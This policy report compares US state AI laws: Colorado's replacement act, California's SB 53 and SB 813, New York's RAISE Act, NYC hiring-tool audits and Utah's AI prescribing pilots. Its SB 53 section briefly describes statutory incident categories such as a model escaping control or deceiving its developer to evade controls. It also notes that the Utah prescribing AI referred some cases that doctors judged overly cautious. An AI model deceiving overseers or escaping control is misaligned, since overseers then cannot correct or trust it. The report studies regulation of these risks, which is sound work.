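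Among the legal bases for the new rules, the draft cites the rulemaking power that the legislature created in the 2024 law. The reason may be a drafting error in SB 26-189. Most of that act starts in January, but a few sections took effect immediately so that the attorney general could begin rulemaking. These include a clause on joining parties to lawsuits, but not the neighbouring one that lets him define "materially influence". A company that opposes his definition might raise this in court.

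Business groups mainly asked for more time. The US Chamber of Commerce pointed out that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply, and asked for at least twelve months between the rules and the first duties. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also argued that several provisions went beyond the statute, including a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also feared conflicts with existing laws.

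Attorney General Weiser offered no extension, but he promised in a cover letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber objected that this promise is not binding. That objection is reasonable, because Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027 and his successor could take a different view. The statute gives companies firmer protection by allowing them 60 days to correct a violation, unless it is knowing or repeated, but that provision expires in 2030.

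By contrast, the consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay submitted comments asking for stronger rules, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the hearing.

Colorado's attorney general does not appear to have issued final rules by early December 2026. When Zweifel-Keegan compared Colorado with California on 20 November, California's regulations were final, but he relied on the statute to describe Colorado's law. Davis Polk wrote that the act would take effect in January if the attorney general finished the rules by then. The act contains no such condition, so its duties start on 1 January either way, and a delay would leave companies to interpret them without final rules.

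### A failed law or a corrected draft

Legal commentators have described the replacement both as the end of the 2024 law and as a continuation of it, and the title of LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) combines the two views. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the revision as a shift in focus from the technology itself to its real-world outcomes. This is true of the definitions, which no longer depend on whether a system counts as AI, but it is misleading about discrimination. The 2024 law made companies responsible for biased outcomes, while the new act mostly regulates what they must tell people afterwards.

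The change was arguably a correction, because Colorado fixed its law before anyone had to obey it. The 2024 text's provisions on notice, explanation, data correction and human review all survive in some form. The new act also has support from both parties, which may help it last. If the 2024 law had taken effect on schedule, companies would have set up annual assessments in February 2026 and probably dropped them within months. Germany and Austria, by contrast, replaced laws that platforms had obeyed for years.

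But the postponements also meant that the law protected nobody. People who apply for jobs, loans and flats in Colorado will have waited more than two and a half years between the signing of the act and the first duties taking effect. Lawmakers removed the impact assessments because of objections to them, not because the assessments had proved useless or too expensive. If large employers had carried them out even once, Colorado would know how often they revealed bias and what they cost. The French camera trial at least produced some results, though they were weak.

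Nobody appears to have published figures on what companies spent preparing for the 2024 law. The closest figure is economist Will Reinhart's forecast that a similar California rule would cost about $20,000 per company in the first year. Reason Foundation, which cites the forecast, notes that the California rule applied to larger businesses. The forecast does not show what anyone in Colorado paid, since it was for a different rule. The Chamber complained that the attorney general had not published a quantitative analysis of the new rules, although state law let anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the rules' publication.

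Some of the preparation is probably still useful. A vendor that had documented its training data, known limits and monitoring instructions can use most of that in 2027, because the new act requires similar documentation. A list of the systems that affect decisions about people is useful under either law. Companies that had built risk programmes and impact assessments solely for Colorado lost more, though they may reuse that work for customers who ask for it or for the EU's rules. Companies that did nothing and waited for the legislature to change its mind lost least, and they may do the same the next time a state passes an AI law with a distant start date.

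## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California's legislature also passed an ambitious AI bill in 2024, a few months after Colorado's, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislature rewrote to resemble SB 53. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. Both contain clauses that apply if the federal government adopts similar rules.

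### A veto and an expert report

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and undergo regular outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law that California eventually passed.

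Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom objected to the bill because it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. In his veto message he also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He accepted that California might have to act alone rather than wait for Congress, provided that evidence supported what it did.

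After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose a framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener's new bill, SB 53, put parts of it into law. The legislature left out an important recommendation on third-party assessments. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030. The committee chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final text only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

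### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These definitions come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a research database of AI laws.

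Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defined in the terms that the FRONTIER Act later used. The definition covers deaths, injuries or property damage only if they come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activities of the federal government.

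Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using models inside the company. The company chooses its own answers, but it must follow its framework and can be fined if it does not. An ambitious framework is therefore riskier to publish than a vague one. The law partly compensates for this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

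Each time a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

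Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four types of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
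- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, though other laws might require it to. The state would therefore miss some of the reports that would most help it prevent a disaster.

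The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Only the state's general whistleblower law protects engineers on other teams.

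Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* applies them only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

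### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes also followed pressure from the technology industry.

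Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate bill repealed the original article and moved the law's start from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027. The original 90 days, counted from the signing in December, ended about a week before the amendments became law, so the stricter original may formally have applied for a short time. The table follows the texts of the two laws and the comparison in the law firm Cooley's article *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

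| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $5 million of computing on one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a model distilled from one | Over 10^26 operations | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same as amended RAISE Act |
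| Release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

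Most of the convergence came from New York giving up its stricter rules. It dropped the audits and the ban on dangerous releases, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. However, it also lowered the casualty threshold, which made the law stricter by covering smaller disasters. New York adopted two California requirements that its original bill lacked, the transparency report for each model and the quarterly summaries on internal use. The amendments moved the two laws apart on whistleblowers, because New York removed its special protection for employees and SB 53 has one.

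New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and the period can begin as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If a developer learns on a Monday morning that its model has probably caused a death after escaping its control, it must report to New York by Thursday morning, before an internal investigation is likely to finish. It has until the Tuesday two weeks later to report to California, but a company that has already written the New York report has little reason to wait that long.

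The amendments also created a registration system. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contact people to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The state will publish a list of the companies that file and divide the cost of supervision among them. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research, as is Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

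The most important difference may be the regulator's power to write rules. New York gave supervision to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long experience with banks and their reports of cyberattacks. The office may adopt rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power, so the state's requirements will change only if the legislature amends them.

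### Preparing for a federal law

Both laws let developers replace a state incident report with a federal one. The state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the state rule. New York, unlike California, still requires developers to send it copies of any reports that the federal standard requires, at the same time as they send them to the federal government.

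Guidance documents qualify under these clauses, so a state can make a voluntary federal standard binding. If a federal office published voluntary advice on incident reports and California designated it, a developer that had chosen to follow the advice would violate state law by departing from it.

The clauses cover only incident reports, so federal safety plans, audits or transparency reports would not replace the state versions unless Congress preempted state law or the states amended their own laws. Differing deadlines also limit the clauses. California could easily have accepted the 15-day deadline in the June 2026 federal draft as equivalent, but New York, which requires reports within 72 hours, could hardly have done so. The clauses are most useful if Congress sets minimum standards that states may exceed or an agency acts without preempting the states, and they become unnecessary if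 Congress bars states from setting stricter rules.

SB 53 also yields to federal power in ways that the RAISE Act does not. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. For example, if a Defense Department contract for a model required secrecy about an accident that SB 53 required the developer to report, the contract would prevail. A federal agency could therefore keep some information out of California's reporting system by contract, without any new law. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but this would be true without the provision.

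SB 53 is itself a higher-level law for California's cities and counties, and it overrides any local rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This clause resembles the federal ceilings that state politicians oppose, but unlike the 2025 moratorium, it came with new duties for developers. It probably matters little to local governments, since few cities would want to supervise frontier developers. The RAISE Act has no such clause.

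Neither law accepts reports made to European authorities, so a developer that reports an incident there must still report it separately to California and New York. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The safety documents companies prepare for the EU and the states overlap a good deal, because the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also calls for a safety framework. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate international standards, so they can reuse much of their European analysis.

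### Compute as a definition

Lawmakers have kept using a threshold of 10^26 operations after several of the laws and proposals that contained it failed or were revoked. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it for federal reporting until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047 combined it with a cost threshold. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's 2026 law kept it without the cost threshold, and the June 2026 federal draft also adopted it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated models by size, then signed SB 53, which also does so but imposes lighter duties.

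A compute threshold is attractive because developers know before training whether the law will apply. SB 53 lists this among the qualities of a good definition, along with being simple and verifiable by outsiders. A model's capabilities are what matter for safety, but developers often discover them only after training, and test results depend on who runs the tests and how.

The drawback of a computing threshold is that the link between computing power and danger changes. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold can in time match an older one above it. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, makes this easier. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version does not. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller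 companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

Later training also counts toward the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated model is a frontier model, although the original was not. If a different company did the extra training, the model would still cross the threshold, but it is unclear whether that company would be a frontier developer, since it used only 3 × 10^25 operations itself. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

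So far, the 10^26 threshold has caused little definitional lock-in between American states, because each later law copied it. It does not match the EU's threshold, however. The AI Act, adopted more than a year before SB 53, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore subject to the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but to none under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. California could have adopted the EU's number but chose the one already familiar in American policy.

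Lock-in could become a larger problem when somebody wants to change the figure. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to align them with any federal definition where this fits the law's purposes. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office will recommend updates from 2028, and Illinois would have to amend its own law. Unless all three legislatures agreed on a new figure, companies would have to follow more than one.

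The revenue threshold may cause trouble sooner. A new laboratory with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework in California or New York. Under the FRONTIER Act's tests, it would need a safety plan and a yearly audit. If Congress passed those tests as a floor, developers would have to work out their status separately under each law.

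### The first year

SB 53's effects are hard to see from outside. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so a framework on a company's website does not show that the law worked. The law makes these documents compulsory and lets the attorney general sue over false statements and broken promises. Cooley's comparison, written three months after SB 53 took effect, mentions no lawsuit or penalty, though that was early for a case.

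Incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised, combined figures on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. These figures and the Department of Technology's review are due just as a new Congress meets, so federal lawmakers could have this evidence before they write a bill. The evidence may be limited, since a report of no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow or that companies did not report.

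New York set up its AI supervisor during 2026. The office had its first full-time employee by September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Spain similarly set up its supervisor before the AI Act applied, but New York's will be able to recover its costs from the companies it oversees.

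If Congress later overrides the RAISE Act, the staff and their experience may still be useful. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential safety reports with other states. This would give states something like a national reporting system without action by Congress, but only states with staff who can interpret the reports would benefit much.

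### California's law on independent verification

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which takes up the recommendation on third parties that SB 53 mostly left out. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

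The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* explicitly states that the bill does not require any developer to undergo an audit and that designation is not a state endorsement of an AI system. Auditors may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an audited system, the audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A good audit may therefore help a company in court, which gives it a modest reason to volunteer.

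The July version of the bill would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Senate approved the final version, without the commission, by 37 votes to none. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not assess whether a company's controls meet state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) treats the two laws as a single framework.

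The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards for AI audits were still developing. The final text of SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements. OpenAI supported both bills while urging Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The company would presumably prefer a federal test based on a model's capabilities over the states' test based on computing power.

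California now has a plan for approving auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, and a developer could meet that requirement by using an organisation that California has designated. However, the first Illinois audits will probably begin before California has designated any auditors, because the Illinois requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, the same day that California's criteria are due.

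The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers about audits of catastrophic risk. SB 813 might survive this ban too, because it places its obligations on auditors and a state agency. But if the federal government licensed its own assessors, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, few developers would have much use for California's list of auditors.

### A national template or rules from two states

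Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and Hochul described the RAISE Act as creating a "unified benchmark". Illinois then modelled its law on both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard, because developers will operate the same models in those states as in the rest of the country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

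*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to an "emerging patchwork". The California, New York and Illinois laws share their definitions and the main documents that companies must publish, but their other duties differ. New York, unlike California, requires registration and charges fees. Only Illinois requires audits. California and Illinois have whistleblower rules, while New York dropped its own. A company can write one framework for all three states, but its list of other duties grows each time another state legislates.

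State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). That combined share matters more for enforcement than for disclosure, since a company could hardly withdraw from all three states to avoid a fine. One state would be enough for disclosure, because people in every state can read a framework that a company publishes for California.

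Similar laws are also easier to defend politically. While New York's bill awaited signature, MultiState (2025) suggested that coordination could strengthen the two laws against federal preemption. Coordination would make little difference in court, because a federal statute that overrides state rules on frontier safety would do so whether or not the rules matched. But it weakens the argument in Executive Order 14365 that companies would otherwise face "50 discordant" state standards (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

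Another objection is that these laws can affect people in Ohio or Texas, who have no vote in California or New York. How serious this is depends on the kind of rule. The RAISE Act as first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that could not release a model in New York might well have withheld it everywhere, so a New York court could in practice have decided what the rest of the country could use. The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 mainly require companies to publish documents, report accidents and keep their own promises. These duties give people in other states more information without taking any product away from them.

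The two laws also differ in territorial scope. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but that includes almost any model a company offers nationally. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state.

The democratic objection would become stronger if the states returned to ideas they dropped. According to Spangler, Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which SB 1047 would also have required. The RAISE Act's rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably take a new statute. Mandatory audits could return sooner. A New York State Senate (2026) bill introduced in May would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year, and from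 2029 the verifier would need state accreditation. That would bring New York closer to Illinois and further from California, where audits remain voluntary.

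## New York City's hiring audits and Utah's supervised pilots

New York State dropped mandatory audits from its law on frontier models, but New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring software since July 2023. The city council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021. Congress has never required anything similar. Utah's legislature took almost the opposite approach in 2024, letting a new state office suspend existing rules for a few companies at a time so that officials could watch the technology in use before lawmakers wrote permanent rules. No federal law has displaced either measure.

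### How the New York audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to the research institute Data & Society's comment on the draft rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines start at $500 and can reach about $1,500 for each later violation (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

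The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio. For each group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the software selected by the share in the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose software chooses which of a company's 900 applicants get an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
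| Black men | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.95 |
| White women | 300 | 114 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.65 |

If the auditor compared only men with women, the ratio for women would be 0.88. Comparing only white with Black applicants would give a ratio of 0.82 for Black applicants. Both ratios are above 0.8, the level below which US regulators have traditionally seen a sign of possible discrimination. The city's rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race, which reveal the 0.65 ratio for Black women.

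The law sets no minimum ratio, so the company in the example must publish the 0.65 but may keep using the software. A rejected applicant could still cite the figure in a lawsuit under existing discrimination law. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

Some tools score every applicant and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, even if the company interviews only the top 5% and nearly all of them are men.

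Results also depend on the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that employers normally use data on their own past applicants, and that the law does not stop them from leaving out certain periods as long as they disclose it. Under the rules, the auditor decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems they met while building software for these audits. Their company sells such software, so they have a commercial interest in audits, but no obvious interest in pointing out the weaknesses of New York's.

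### Which tools count

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

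New York City's law clearly covers software that rejects the lowest-scoring applicants before anyone reads their CVs. But if a recruiter gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%, the score does not outweigh every other factor, so the employer needs no audit, even if the score decides most close cases. Many employers never assign weights, and a manager who glances at the score and then reads the CV can honestly say that the score was one consideration among several. Colorado's new "materially influence" test would cover many more of these cases.

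Employers apply the test themselves. They do not have to register their tools or tell the city why they think a tool is exempt, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a score carried. Employers also have a reason to read the test narrowly, because publishing a ratio of 0.65 makes a lawsuit more likely, while a missing audit usually goes unnoticed.

### What researchers and the comptroller found

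In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with nothing on its website might have no covered tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law. They called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, or, as the researchers suggested, employers with worse results may have used their discretion to stay outside the law's scope.

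The study covered the first months of enforcement, when some employers may still have been preparing. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance.

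The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies that both DCWP and the comptroller's team reviewed. DCWP found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's team found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog. The 17 cases were not proven violations, but the gap is too wide to put down to differences of opinion. DCWP also relied heavily on complaints and received only two in the two years. Few candidates would know they had grounds to complain, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

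The audit made 13 recommendations, and DCWP agreed to most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Companies that sell compliance services have since predicted a crackdown, including an IT firm that published *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Such companies profit when employers worry about enforcement, and DCWP does not appear to have published figures showing that it has fined more employers. Better enforcement would not change the law's narrow test. An inspector can find that an employer has no audit, but to prove that it needed one, the inspector must reconstruct how much a score counted in past decisions.

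### Utah's agreements

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 149, stops companies from blaming a chatbot when they break consumer protection law. It also created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in July 2024, according to Government Technology. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but that year lawmakers extended it to July 2027.

The office can waive specific state rules for a limited time in any industry, whereas Spain's sandbox waived none. Its director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that a product may be in a legal grey area or plainly against current rules, but the company must argue that the legislature probably would not have meant to block it. If the office accepts the safety plan, it signs a contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, with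 the company and the agency that normally enforces the rules. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025, but the pilot became public only in January 2026. The state's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against the doctors named on the prescriptions for relying on the AI. It also relaxes some telehealth rules.

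In return, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, send the office monthly reports and protect the state from legal claims arising from the pilot. Injured patients can still sue. Either side can end the agreement at any time. If the company breaks the agreement and cannot fix the breach, the waiver lapses and the licensing division can take action against it as usual.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares the prescription with a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, but the 191 drugs it can renew include antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners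 such as apixaban, for which an unnoticed interaction can be dangerous.

The second prescribing pilot began in October 2026. Nolla Health's AI can issue a first prescription for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. Its service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Both pilots reduce medical supervision in stages:

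| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly |
| Length | 12 months from signing | 12 months from launch |

The acne pilot moves through its stages faster, which is defensible because its drugs carry less risk. But the AI's task is harder because there is no earlier doctor's diagnosis to rely on.

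The newer contract, with Nolla (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), fixes some problems with the older one, with Doctronic. Doctronic's twelve months began at signing, so more than two had passed by launch, whereas Nolla's begin when customers can use the service. The newer contract also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

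The two contracts also treat a change in the law differently. If a new law conflicts with the Doctronic agreement and the parties cannot agree on an amendment, the agreement ends on the day the new law took effect. Nolla's agreement ends on that day or on the day the parties agree that no amendment is possible, whichever is later. The later date keeps a company from finding out that its protection ended weeks ago. But a state contract cannot delay a federal law, so the extra time helps only when Utah's own rules change.

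### The medical board and the first results

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the state on who may practise medicine. In April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's head, Alan Smith, a family doctor speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect answered, "And no, you don't have a say in it". *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, adds that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

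The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the data, and Boyd has since set up a joint working group with the board. The dispute was avoidable, because Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board.

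In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's health record from an in-person clinic. It weighed the advantages against how much information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is sensible because many clinics renew routine prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

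About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits either. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate attempts to trick it. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

Results for the first five months came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctors would have wanted more information before renewing. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors thought about a third of these referrals were overly cautious.

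Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first doctor or a second one accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the system's favour because the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked with Doctronic, although the office has begun an independent review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the office's expanded programme includes outside evaluators.

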